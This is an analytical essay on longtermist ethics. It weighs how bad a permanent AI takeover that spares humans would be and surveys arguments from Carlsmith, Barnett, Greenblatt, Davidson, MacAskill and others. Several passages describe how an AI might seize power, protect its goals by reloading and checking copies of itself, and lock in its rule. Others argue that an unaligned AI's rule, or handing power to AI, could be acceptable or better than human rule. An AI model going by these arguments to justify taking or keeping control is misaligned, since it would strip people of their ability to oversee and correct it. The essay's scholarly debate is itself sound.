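The argument so far assumes that permanent disempowerment would be a disaster for the long-term future whether or not people survive. Carlsmith made this the sixth premise of his 2021 argument and gave it a 95% probability if the first five hold. Multiplying the probabilities of the first five gives about a 5.4% chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070, and including the sixth lowers the figure to 5.1%. He rounded this to 5% and later raised it to more than 10%. He admitted that he had not thought very much about the sixth premise.

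Carlsmith's remaining 5% of doubt is mainly about what the AI would do with its power. He is unconvinced by some people's hope that all sufficiently intelligent systems will come to want the same things, perhaps because those things are right. He observes that an AI programmed to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it gets smarter. He also mentions other grounds for optimism, such as the possibility that the AI is happy or partly shares human values.

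That 5% lowers the stakes far more than counting the survivors does. If it means a 5% chance that the future after a takeover is as good as under human control, and the future is otherwise nearly worthless, the stakes fall by 5%. Counting the lives of eight billion survivors lowers them by 6 parts in 10¹⁴. But Carlsmith's 95% also covers takeovers that kill everyone, so it is not an estimate of how bad survival under AI rule would be.

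He also thinks that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right for humanity, and that the systems may have just claims to political rights. He objects to systems that force this on people before anyone understands what is at stake.

A takeover that leaves everyone alive can still destroy almost all of humanity's potential, if we count what is likely rather than what is merely possible. A defender of survival might say that a great human future remains possible as long as humans exist, since the AI could hand back power. Carlsmith points out that in this sense it is also possible for him to jump out of a window, though he won't.

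### If there is a limit to how good the world can be

The calculation assumes that doubling the number of happy people always makes the world twice as good. Many people doubt this. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, with almost no war or needless suffering. Their common-sense intuition is that nobody should trade a guarantee of this world for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. On the total view, the gamble would be easily worth taking, because a 0.1% chance of 10²³ people is worth 10²⁰ people, a billion times as many as live in the utopia.

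Bounded total utilitarianism avoids this result by putting an upper limit on value. More well-being always makes the world better, but by less and less as the total approaches the limit. A simple formula of this kind, chosen here for illustration, is

V = N / (N + K)

where N is the number of people living good lives at one time and K is the number at which the world is half as good as it could possibly be. Under human control, with 10²³ people, V is almost exactly 1. The table shows what happens if a takeover spares all eight billion people and they live well, with a 25% chance that it kills everyone instead.

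| Population at which the world is half as good as possible (K) | Survival share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 80 billion | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 8 trillion | 0.001 | 0.999 |

In the first row, a contented Earth is already near the best possible world. An AI that kept it that way would take away only 9% of what humans could have had, so whether people survive matters a great deal. In the last row, the limit is so high that it barely affects the result.

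MacAskill and Assadi raise several problems for a limit of this kind. If the limit is as low as in the first row, a world of eight billion people who live well has little left to gain, so there is no strong case for longtermism based on how good the future could be. A longtermist needs a higher limit that is still low enough for most surviving civilizations to get close to it.

The limit also makes the value of our actions depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have lived, which seems absurd. And if there are enough aliens, the limit no longer raises the survival share. Suppose 10³⁰ beings elsewhere live good lives. Humans can then change the total only slightly, and over such a small range the curve is almost a straight line. Adding 10²³ people is again about 10¹³ times as good as adding eight billion, so the survival share falls back to 8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

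It is also hard to believe that there is a limit to how bad things can get. A hellish world with ten times as many victims seems about ten times worse. But if goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, the worst futures are far worse than the best ones are good. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that humans could reach about 10²² star systems. They argue that if a common-sense utopia is near the limit of goodness, even a tiny chance that someone uses all those star systems to produce suffering would make human survival bad in expectation.

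### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Some people care that humans exist at all, however many there are. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, suggests that extinction should intuitively be a greater loss than all the individual deaths combined, partly because human history and heritage would also be lost. Normally the species and its civilization continue because people die at different times. Environmental philosophers discuss a similar idea about animals. According to the review *The ethics of species extinctions*, one possible reason it is wrong to drive a species extinct is that the species itself has value, apart from any harm to individual animals.

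This kind of value need not grow with population. Suppose someone thinks humanity's existence accounts for half of the gap in value between extinction and human control. The survival share is then at least 0.5 for any takeover that leaves a lasting human population, even one of a few thousand, and the ratio is at most 0.63 when the chance of extinction is 25%. If they care only about humanity's existence, the survival share is 1 and the ratio equals the chance of extinction.

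However, the person has to value humanity as a share of the whole. If they instead give its existence a fixed value, even one as high as 100 billion good lives, and also count 10²³ possible people in full, the survival share is only about one in a trillion.

Concern for the species can also conflict with concern for its culture. An AI might keep a few thousand people in a reserve and teach them nothing about the past, which would save the species but lose most of its heritage. Or it might preserve every book and recording but no people. Someone who mainly values the way humans keep making and changing their culture might think either outcome loses most of what matters.

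### What most people think

Parfit's prediction about other people's views went untested for decades. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) presented his comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the 99% to 80%, to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

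Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third was greater. The researchers counted people who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

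Another group read a version in which the victims were zebras, and another read one in which the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third group read a version with a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct, and a fourth read that survivors would recover and reach a utopia. The researchers also gave the plain and utopian versions to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

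| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Most people disagreed with Parfit, as he had predicted. Schubert and his colleagues think the main reasons are that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. This fits the higher figures for zebras and sterility, though the increase for sterility was not statistically significant in the US sample. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit.

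The high figures for the utopian version are harder to interpret, because that version changed several things at once. In it, the future would be wonderful, survivors were certain to recover, and extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The loss of culture alone could have changed the answers of people who care about it.

None of the versions described survivors who lose control of their future, so the results do not show how people would judge a takeover that most of humanity survives. Someone who finds extinction uniquely bad because it rules out a utopia might think the same about permanent disempowerment, while someone who was thinking of the victims might not. A useful follow-up study would replace recovery in the 80% outcome with permanent rule by an AI.

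The US and student samples were the team's own replications, and no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports related surveys from the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. Between 66% and 70% of respondents said extinction within the next century would be bad, compared with 78% who called human extinction bad in a US survey by Schubert's team. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

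Most people still did not treat preventing extinction as overwhelmingly important. Americans ranked it sixth of eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought prevention should be society's highest priority only if the chance were at least 30%. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%.

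Coleman and colleagues then gave some Americans a 10-to-15-minute course in multiplying the probability of a disaster by how bad it would be, and told them to use the method in their answers. The trained group gave extinction no higher priority than an untrained group did, and its median estimate of the likelihood of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group.

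## What a future run by AI would be worth

The tiny survival share in the last section depends on the assumption that an AI civilization would have no value of its own. An AI that took over would probably settle the stars, and the minds it created might have lives worth living. If its civilization were as good as a human one, then on the total view a takeover would barely reduce the value of the future, even if it killed everyone.

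### Replacement instead of an empty universe

Barnett thinks people are wrong to apply Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste to AI. A large enough asteroid would kill everyone and might leave nothing that could ever spread through the universe. An AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and could build its own civilization. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". He agrees it would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but doesn't count the 10²³ future lives in Bostrom's estimate as lost, because AIs would take the place of those people.

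The contrast with an asteroid is imperfect because intelligent life might evolve on Earth again and, as one of Barnett's readers pointed out, aliens might settle the stars if humans didn't. But if aliens exist, we also have another reason to fear a worthless AI civilization, because it might occupy stars that they would have used well.

Let a be the value of the AI's civilization as a fraction of the value of the future under human control. If a is the same whether or not the AI spares people, the stakes of a takeover on the total view are almost exactly (1 − a) × H. With H at 100, the stakes are 100 if a is 0, 50 if a is 0.5, 10 if a is 0.9 and −20 if a is 1.2. The ratio from earlier sections doesn't show this effect. It compares takeovers in general with takeovers that kill everyone, and it stays close to 1 whenever a is below 1 because the AI builds its civilization in both. If a is 0.9,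 cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth a tenth as much as an equal cut in the risk of an asteroid that leaves nothing behind.

Barnett's 2024 essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, concludes that on the total view alignment work is plausibly close to neutral. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance that it does harm at more than 30%, and perhaps more than 40%. But on the total view, work with a 40% chance of doing harm can still be very valuable. If it has a 60% chance of improving the future by the same amount, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if the improvement were certain, which is still astronomical. Even if *a* averaged 0.999, the remaining 0.1% of 10²³ people would be 10²⁰, more than ten billion times as many as are alive today.

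Rough neutrality alone therefore doesn't justify Barnett's focus on people alive now. He also needs his claim, examined in the next section, that we can't predict our effects on the far future or that those effects fade.

### Whether the AIs would be conscious

Barnett thinks a misaligned AI that fills the universe with paperclips could well be conscious and get satisfaction from them, much as some people get satisfaction from luxury watches, though many people imagine it would feel nothing. He points out that many people believe octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved more than once, it may arise easily in sophisticated minds. He adds that most theories of consciousness describe it in terms of information processing, which computers can do. According to global workspace theory,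 for example, a mind is conscious of something when information about it becomes available to many parts of the mind at once.

Bostrom worried about a future full of economic activity with nobody to enjoy it, which he called "a Disneyland without children". In 2026 Barnett replied that this worry assumes, without justification, that biological brains have a special quality that computers cannot reproduce.

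The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was less sure that AIs would feel pleasure and pain. He suggested that an animal must learn and act with the same brain at the same time, and may need pain to learn. Today's AI systems mostly learn in a separate training process, and the part that does the thinking never receives the score used to train it. Shah gave this kind of argument a 20% chance of being right, and said he had more or less made the number up.

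AIs might matter morally even if they aren't conscious. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI* describes philosophical views on which a being can deserve moral consideration because it has preferences or goals, even if it feels nothing. On those views, an AI that wanted paperclips and got them might count as doing well. One reader objected that the best reason for altruism may be that we should care about consciousness.

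Doubt about whether computers can be conscious lowers the value of a human future as well as an AI one, so it has less effect on the comparison. Most of the people in a human future might be digital, as in Bostrom's higher estimate of 10³⁸ minds. Suppose there is a 70% chance that digital minds can be conscious, and that an AI civilization would create half as many happy ones as a human civilization would. The AI future is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 10³⁸ and the human future about 0.7 × 10³⁸, so their ratio, a, is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the chance were 10%.

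Doubt about AI consciousness matters if humans would never create many digital minds. It also matters if only some AI systems are conscious, because humans who cared about the difference could try to build the conscious kind, while an indifferent AI would have no reason to.

### What those in power would aim for

Barnett's other main argument is that humans are not very good utilitarians. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings, and people in many countries are having fewer children. The conscious creatures that people do bring into existence in large numbers are mostly raised for food. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. AI workers would then be conscious only if conscious workers were cheaper or better, and the same would be true in an economy run by misaligned AI.

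Greenblatt replied that nearly all the value in a very large future would come from someone deliberately trying to create it. A computer running minds designed to have wonderful lives could contain far more value than the same computer running a factory, even if the factory's software were conscious. If so, we should compare what humans and AIs would do with the resources they set aside for doing good. Selfishness reduces those resources for both, so it is not obviously a reason to prefer either.

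He also thinks that altruists might end up with a disproportionately large share of the universe. If 10% of people (weighted by wealth) wanted to create good lives and the other 90% competed for status, the 90% might mostly want scarce things such as land on Earth. The 10% could then buy most of the computing power cheaply.

Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge on values like his own much more than AIs would. He thinks that even if two agents both tried to create good experiences, one could easily get less than 1% as much value as the other from the same computing power, judged by the other's standards.

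Barnett answered that happiness counts just as much when someone pursues it selfishly, and that there might be far more AIs than humans to be happy. Greenblatt replied that about ten billion people enjoying themselves would be a negligible part of a very large future, and that current training methods would probably give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world rather than about their own experiences. Greenblatt's first point is right if deliberate altruists of any kind control even a small share of the stars. It is less clear that human altruists would do more good than AI ones, and Greenblatt did not claim to have shown this.

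Shah offered a toy model to support this. It assumes there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them in equal shares, including yours. Under human control, your values get a thousandth of the weight. If an AI's values are a random sample from the million, yours get a millionth of the weight on average, however many sets the AI holds. In this model, human control is therefore worth a thousand times as much to you as AI control.

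The factor applies only if the AI's values are random. Barnett thinks they won't be, because developers train AI systems on huge amounts of human writing. If there were a 50% chance that an AI inherited the same mix of values as humans, your values would get about half as much weight under AI rule as under human control, so *a* would be about 0.5.

Barnett also compared AI with ordinary generational change, arguing that utilitarianism hardly existed a thousand years ago, so if values are that fragile, we should worry about our descendants' values too. Shah agreed that changes between generations could be bad, but he expects future humans to share much more of his background than AIs would. He added that powerful AI may soon let people set their culture's values more deliberately.

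Much of this disagreement was about what "unaligned" means. Barnett explained that he meant the AI that companies would build by default, with the usual training in being helpful. Its preferences would differ from humans' only in the way that an employee's differ from an employer's, and it would still be mostly docile and law-abiding. That may describe many AI systems, but not one that has seized effectively all power from humans. Even if Barnett is right about a typical unaligned AI, a could be much lower for the AIs that take over.

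### Good successors

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Christiano considers which AIs we should be willing to hand the future to. He distinguishes this question from whether an AI deserves moral concern. It could be wrong to mistreat an AI because it can suffer, even if getting what it wants would make the universe almost worthless.

Some people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents might be for their children. Christiano thinks it is just as accurate to compare AIs with corporations, and asks us to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. Like Greenblatt, he thinks the AI's preferences matter much more than its experiences. Even if the AI happened to want things that turned out to be conscious, the result would probably have little value, because nobody would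 be trying to make those beings' lives good.

He does think some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and describes a way to find one. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written partly with a language model, sets out the steps in his essay. We would simulate evolution on a computer until it produced a civilization slightly less advanced than ours. We would then test whether its members were "nice", and hand them control of our world only if they were. They would count as nice if they would do the same for a civilization they had simulated. The idea is a version of the golden rule, since civilizations that adopted this policy could rescue one another's futures when they failed to align their own AI.

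The commentary notes that the simulated people would probably suffer, that they might pretend to be nice, and that Christiano does not say exactly what niceness is. But the test still helps us think about takeovers. An AI that has seized power has not passed it, and taking control from the people who made it is some evidence that it would fail.

Christiano would rather build an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because people who keep control can think for longer and still hand over power later. He treats an unaligned successor as a Plan B in case alignment proves too difficult.

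The option to wait is valuable only if people would use it well, and some writers doubt they would. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, once it has been tested and shown to be aligned and willing to change its moral views in response to good arguments. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would be worth less than 10% as much as the best possible world. Bentham's Bulldog also expects that if humans don't hand over these decisions, nobody will steer the future by any moral view, and guesses that such a future would be worth less than 10% as much as the compromise.

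Suppose the best world is worth 100, the compromise 10 and the unguided future 1. If an AI took over and had a 10% chance of producing the compromise and a 90% chance of producing a worthless world, the expected value would be 1, the same as the unguided future. But if humans also had a 10% chance of choosing the compromise later, human control would be worth (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9, and the AI would need a 19% chance of producing the compromise to match it. Even if human control would probably lead to the unguided future, much of its value can come from the chance that people later choose something better.

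### Rule by an AI or by a few humans

If humans keep control of AI, one person or a small group could still use it to seize power. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than this.

Davidson argues that today's AI systems already live up to human moral standards better than most people do. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers mostly reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can watch their behavior much more closely than anyone can watch a child's. He expects good behavior to become harder to instill, because developers will probably train future systems mainly on automated tasks such as programming, which reward completing the task. He thinks AIs trained this way might waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot that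 humans value.

However, the comparison should be between the AIs and humans who would seize power, because most never would. Davidson thinks AIs' values are better than humans' on average but also much harder to predict. Suppose AIs' values score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 30, and humans' score 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow bell curves and only those who score below 20 would seize power, the AIs who do so average about 6 and the humans about 17, even though AIs score higher overall.

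Davidson doesn't fully accept this picture. He sees a takeover as only moderate evidence that an AI has bad values, because whether someone seizes power depends less on their goals than on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom. Humans who take over are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some might be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson thinks sadism and vengefulness are less likely in an AI. But a human ruler who already has everything has less reason to mistreat people.

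Several readers objected that AI systems often learn goals their trainers did not intend, especially when they learn by trial and error. One thought Davidson would be right if developers trained AIs only on human text with a little feedback, but wrong if they relied heavily on rewarding results. If alignment is hard, takeover is more likely and the AIs that take over probably have worse values.

Even if Davidson is right, preventing AI takeover could be very valuable, because human control might not end in dictatorship. Suppose shared human rule is worth 100, and rule by a dictator or by an AI is worth 10. If a third of futures under human control end in dictatorship, H is 70 and the stakes of an AI takeover are 60. If none do, the stakes are 90. But some ways of preventing AI takeover might do little good. If a company made its AI perfectly obedient, and this cut the chance of AI takeover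 by one percentage point but raised the chance of a takeover by the company by the same amount, the expected value of the future would not change.

### The charge of human bias

The effective altruism movement tries to do as much good as possible and treats everyone's interests impartially. In *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* (August 2026), JKM, a member of the movement, argues that its longtermists forget this impartiality when they think about AI, and so overrate the importance of human survival, of humans keeping power, and of aligning AI with human values. All three matter most if humans would create a better future than whoever replaced them, which JKM thinks people usually assume without argument. JKM would rather improve the futures in which we survive, partly by working on the welfare of digital minds.

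One of the two replies JKM expected is that an impartial person can still prefer human control. Shah's argument is an example, since it gives humans no special status and would favor AIs over humans if we had better evidence about the AIs' values. JKM finds this reply plausible.

The other reply is that there is nothing wrong with favoring humans. A reader, Nick Laing, was happy for longtermists to have this bias and did not think they were hiding it. He suggested one school of research that openly serves human interests and another that tries to be impartial. JKM was disappointed, asking who could be impartial if effective altruists couldn't.

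Only the second reply gives people a special reason to care whether humans live on under AI rule, which raises their survival share.

An impartial view also has to count how humans might treat AIs. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them endanger us. If humans kept power by mistreating large numbers of such systems, H would be lower, perhaps much lower on views that prioritize reducing suffering.

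### Survival as evidence about the AI's values

So far, a has been the same whether or not the AI spares people. But AIs that spare people are more likely to care about them, as in the earlier example of caring and indifferent AIs. An AI that learned to care about people may also have learned to value happiness, friendship and other things humans value.

Suppose an AI-run future is worth 10% as much as a human-run one on average, but 20% as much if the AI spares humans. A takeover then loses 90% of the human-run future's value on average, and 80% when people survive. Almost all of that difference comes from what the sparing AIs do with the rest of the universe, with the survivors' own lives adding very little.

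We can get these figures by imagining 80 takeovers. In 16, the AI has partly humane values, always spares people and creates a future worth 50. In the other 64, the AI is indifferent and creates a future worth nothing, though it spares people in 24 of them, perhaps because they are useful or because it expects a reward from distant agents. People therefore survive in 40 takeovers. The average future is worth (16 × 50) / 80 = 10 across all takeovers and (16 × 50) / 40 = 20 across those with survivors.

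In this example, the chance of extinction is 50%. Greenblatt's 25% would not fit the other numbers unless some AI futures were worse than nothing. If people survived in 75% of takeovers and those futures were worth 20, they alone would bring the average to 15. Someone who lowers the chance of extinction to 25% therefore has to change one of the other numbers, and which one depends on why people are more likely to survive.

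| Why people survive | Chance of extinction | Value if people survive | Average value | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Indifferent AIs spare people more often | 25% | 13 | 10 | 90 |
| More AIs are partly humane | 25% | 40 | 30 | 70 |

In the second row, indifferent AIs spare people in 44 cases instead of 24. Billions more people live, which matters a great deal on a person-affecting view but barely changes the stakes on the total view. In the third row, 48 of the 80 AIs are humane, and the stakes fall by more than a fifth. Evidence that people would survive a takeover therefore lowers the longtermist stakes only if it is also evidence that the AI would have better values. For the same reason, shelters that helped people survive an indifferent AI would add almost nothing on the total view, while work that made a future AI slightly more humane, in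 case it took over anyway, could add a lot.

An AI could also kill everyone and still have values that the total view rates highly. If it wanted as much happiness as possible, it might see humans as an inefficient use of energy and replace them with happier minds. If 8 of the 40 takeovers that kill everyone were like this, and each led to a future worth 100, the average future after extinction would be worth 20, the same as the average with survivors. Survival would then be no evidence of a better future. But such AIs may be rare. Greenblatt doubts that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone for this kind of gain.

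## Whether the loss of control would last

Extinction cannot be undone, but people who survive an AI takeover might one day regain control, so disempowerment is as bad as longtermists say only if it lasts. If people regained control after fifty years, and the AI had done little irreversible damage by then, a longtermist would see the takeover as a disaster that left most of humanity's future open.

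The chance that humans regain control should be estimated separately from the chance that they survive, because an AI might be very likely to spare people yet almost certain never to give up power.

### What a 10% chance of recovery is worth

Let r be the chance that survivors regain control, and let s₀ be the survival share if they never do. If recovery gives humans everything they would have had without the takeover, then

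s = r + (1 − r)s₀

On the total view, s₀ is only 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ when eight billion survivors stay on Earth and humans could otherwise have numbered 10²³. If r, the chance of recovery, is 10%, s rises to 0.1. A 10% chance of 10²³ people is worth 10²² people, more than a trillion times the eight billion survivors. If the AI gave the survivors a galaxy, worth about 1% of what humans could have had, the chance of recovery would still contribute over ten times as much as the galaxy.

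The case for preventing a takeover changes much less. The table gives the ratio for different chances of recovery. It omits the value of the survivors' own lives, which is too small to show.

| Chance that survivors regain control (r) | e = 10% | e = 25% | e = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.925 | 0.990 |
| 50% | 0.550 | 0.625 | 0.950 |

If r, the chance of recovery, is 10%, preventing a loss of control is worth only about 9% more to someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely than to someone who thinks it is 10% likely. If r is 50%, it is worth 73% more. So a longtermist can accept Redwood Research's claim that the odds of extinction should hardly affect what we do only if they think recovery is unlikely.

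The formula overstates the value of recovery if the AI has already settled the stars. If survivors regained control of only 1% of what they would otherwise have had, a 10% chance of recovery would add 0.1% to the survival share instead of 10%.

It is also easy to count an AI's good values twice. In the earlier example of 80 takeovers, 16 involve a partly humane AI that creates a future worth 50, and people survive in 40. If survivors regain control in 10% of those 40, there are four recoveries. If all four happen under indifferent AIs, each raises the value of the future from 0 to 100, and the average future after a takeover rises from 10 to 15. But humane AIs seem more likely to hand power back. If all four happen under them, each adds only 50, because those futures were already worth 50, and the average rises to 12.5.

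### Ways back, and why they might fail

Survivors might benefit from disagreements between AIs. Bales points out that if several AIs compete and none can defeat the rest, humans could ally with some against others. He is discussing how humans might resist a takeover, but survivors could also try this afterwards. He also suggests that AIs that care about people might set up institutions that limit what other AIs can do to humans.

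However, an AI faction would want allies who could help it win, and survivors would have no armies, factories or computers of their own. Rivalry between AIs could also kill people. Christiano thought war between AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die, so a world of competing AIs might have both a higher r and a higher e.

Humans might instead regain power by bargaining. An AI that needed human help during the takeover might promise its helpers a share of power and keep the promise. Bales adds that AIs might leave the Earth alone if humans had very destructive weapons and could still use them after being attacked. But humans with such weapons would not have lost effectively all power, and the weapons might protect only the Earth. If humans ran the Earth while AIs ran the rest of the galaxy, Bales would still count humanity as largely disenfranchised. On the total view, this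 outcome is hardly better than extinction.

Some AIs might rule people only temporarily. An AI could be strong enough to control humans but still need their labor or fear their resistance. Bales suggests in a footnote that once it outgrew this stage it might leave people alone, particularly if its goals were limited. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would have no such reason to leave the stars to humans.

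Finally, an AI in power could change its mind. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill grants that even a world dictator might later give up power or reflect on their values. He thinks dictators are less likely to reflect, because they never have to justify anything to critics.

An AI could also prevent itself from changing. MacAskill describes how a government could use AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The government would train an AI to want the constitution enforced, put it in charge of police and military robots, and store copies of it in many places. It would periodically reload the original and use it to check whether the working copies had drifted. An AI in power could protect its own goals in the same way, and it would have a reason to, because its current goals are less likely to be achieved if it later adopts different ones. Even if its goals did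 drift, most possible changes would not lead it to hand power back to humans.

### Rulers who do not die

Dictatorships often collapse after the dictator dies, but software doesn't age. MacAskill asks us to imagine that Stalin had been able to copy his mind and fill the government, the police and the army with the copies. AI rulers could do this from the start.

Rulers with advanced technology might also choose what later generations want. MacAskill expects that people living under a future dictator would mostly support the regime, because someone would have designed them to. If an AI did this to the survivors' descendants, humans alive a thousand years later might not want control back.

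An AI would not need permanent control at first. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their rule for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 5% chance of losing power in its first 10 years, 2.5% in the next 20, 1.25% in the next 40, and so on, with each period twice as long and half as risky as the last. The chance that it ever loses power is then slightly under 10%, and more than half of that falls in the first decade. If the risk instead stayed at 5% every decade, the AI would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. So r depends heavily on whether the AI's rule becomes more secure over time. In both cases, r would be lower than the chance that the AI loses power, since another AI might replace it.

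Early space settlement could make the loss of control permanent sooner. One of Hutchinson's readers suggested that the values and institutions behind the first missions to other galaxies may last. Hutchinson replied that later, faster probes might overtake the first ones. But MacAskill thinks that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Later probes could not overtake those by much. If star systems are also easier to defend than to attack, which he thinks is plausible, whoever arrives first could keep them.

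A peaceful change would still be possible. In MacAskill's description, the spacecraft build radio telescopes at their destinations to receive further instructions. An AI that changed its mind could tell its colonies to make room for humans, if the colonies still obeyed it. But if survivors overthrew the AI on Earth, its colonies might not obey them.

### The case that most effects fade

Hutchinson's essay asks why longtermists have shifted their attention from human extinction to other dangers, such as a small group of people using AI to seize power. The shift makes her uneasy because she thinks our actions usually stop mattering, often within years and especially over centuries. Preventing extinction seems to her the clearest exception, because doing so in the next decade would affect the future indefinitely.

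If she is right, disempowerment may fade too. Power might keep changing hands for millions of years, and survivors of a takeover might end up with about as much influence over the future as they would have had without it. Extinction would leave humans with no influence. In that case, for someone who thinks humans would use this influence better than AIs, the survival share is close to 1 and the ratio is close to e. In the middle setting, preventing a takeover is then worth about a quarter as much as it would be if every takeover killed everyone. A longtermist who expects most effects to fade should therefore care a lot about whether people would survive a takeover.

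But preventing extinction might also have only a temporary effect. Another reader, Ben Millwood, pointed out, much as Thorstad does, that we are only delaying extinction unless the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there.

People who expect the risk to fall usually rely on space settlement, which would stop any single disaster from reaching everyone. Millwood replied that settlement might protect ideas and social structures in the same way. If so, it would also protect an AI's rule. He accepts that someone could reasonably think only survival will last, but that view needs an argument. Hutchinson thinks she may have been too quick to treat extinction as certain to last and everything else as certain to fade, and she suspects that her intuitions are a poor guide to a world transformed by superintelligence.

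MacAskill thinks that the constant change in history may end. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. He expects AI to speed up technological progress so much that society eventually discovers nearly everything it can, after which new inventions would no longer threaten whoever is in power. He and Assadi say in *Beyond Existential Risk* that some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

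Whether the loss of control would last is still speculative. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the blog's case that this century could be the most important in history, and calls its main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilization would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. But a billion years is long enough for an enormous loss, and aliens who defeated the AI would have no obvious reason to put humans back in charge.

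### Two very different probabilities

MacAskill also doubts that human extinction would affect the far future as clearly as Hutchinson supposes. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a technological civilization eventually. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If each has a roughly 50% chance of not happening, there is about a 25% chance that no other civilization replaces ours. If these other civilizations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first seems.

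An AI takeover would leave no gap for another civilization to fill, because the AI would already be there. Anyone who thinks a takeover is bad in the long run must therefore judge that an AI's civilization would be worse than ours, not just that any civilization is better than none. MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust that judgment while refusing to judge, for example, whether the long-term future would be better under American or Chinese dominance.

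This is the background to the two figures in his reply to Hutchinson. He gives a probability of under 1% to an event before 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from spreading to other stars, and over 50% to one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of its civilization. He admits that the second figure should be lower if it covers only predictable effects, but not by enough to change his conclusion. Under this division, an AI takeover belongs almost entirely in the second group, whether or not any humans survive it.

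We cannot compare the two probabilities without knowing how large the effects are. A 1% chance of losing everything reduces the future's expected value by 1%, and so does a 50% chance of an event that makes the future 2% worse. MacAskill's contrast supports working on the second group only if its events typically change the future's value by more than 2%, and if we can tell which changes are improvements. An AI takeover could easily change it by more than 2%, since replacing humans with a worthless AI civilization would lose almost everything.

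### If humans would lose control anyway

Barnett thinks that people who want to delay AI for the sake of the far future have to show that a delay would do more than postpone a world run by AI, and that its effects would be permanent and predictable. He observes that experts cannot agree about what housing policy will do in 20 or 30 years, so he finds claims about billions of years hard to believe.

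He is right that a delay matters little in the long run unless it changes whether a takeover happens, not just when. Delaying a takeover from 2040 to 2050 would benefit people alive in the 2040s, but ten years is almost nothing compared with the billions of years that follow.

His point about prediction is less convincing. A reader, Charlie Guthmann, replied that some broad outcomes are easier to foresee than details. Someone watching the first humans appear among the chimpanzees could not have predicted cities, but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate and chimpanzees would become fewer. Similarly, we can ask whether humans or AIs would make better use of the stars without predicting what either would build. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, thought that the difficulty of prediction depends on how much the world changes, not on how many years pass, so rapid progress would make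 the future harder to foresee.

Barnett applied the same reasoning to preventing a takeover. He argued that if humans would eventually lose control anyway, prevention gains only a period of human rule that is very short by astronomical standards. A reader who posts as Denkenberger replied that this argument holds only if the later loss is certain. If it is 99% likely, the remaining 1% chance of lasting human control is still worth 10²¹ people on Bostrom's lower estimate.

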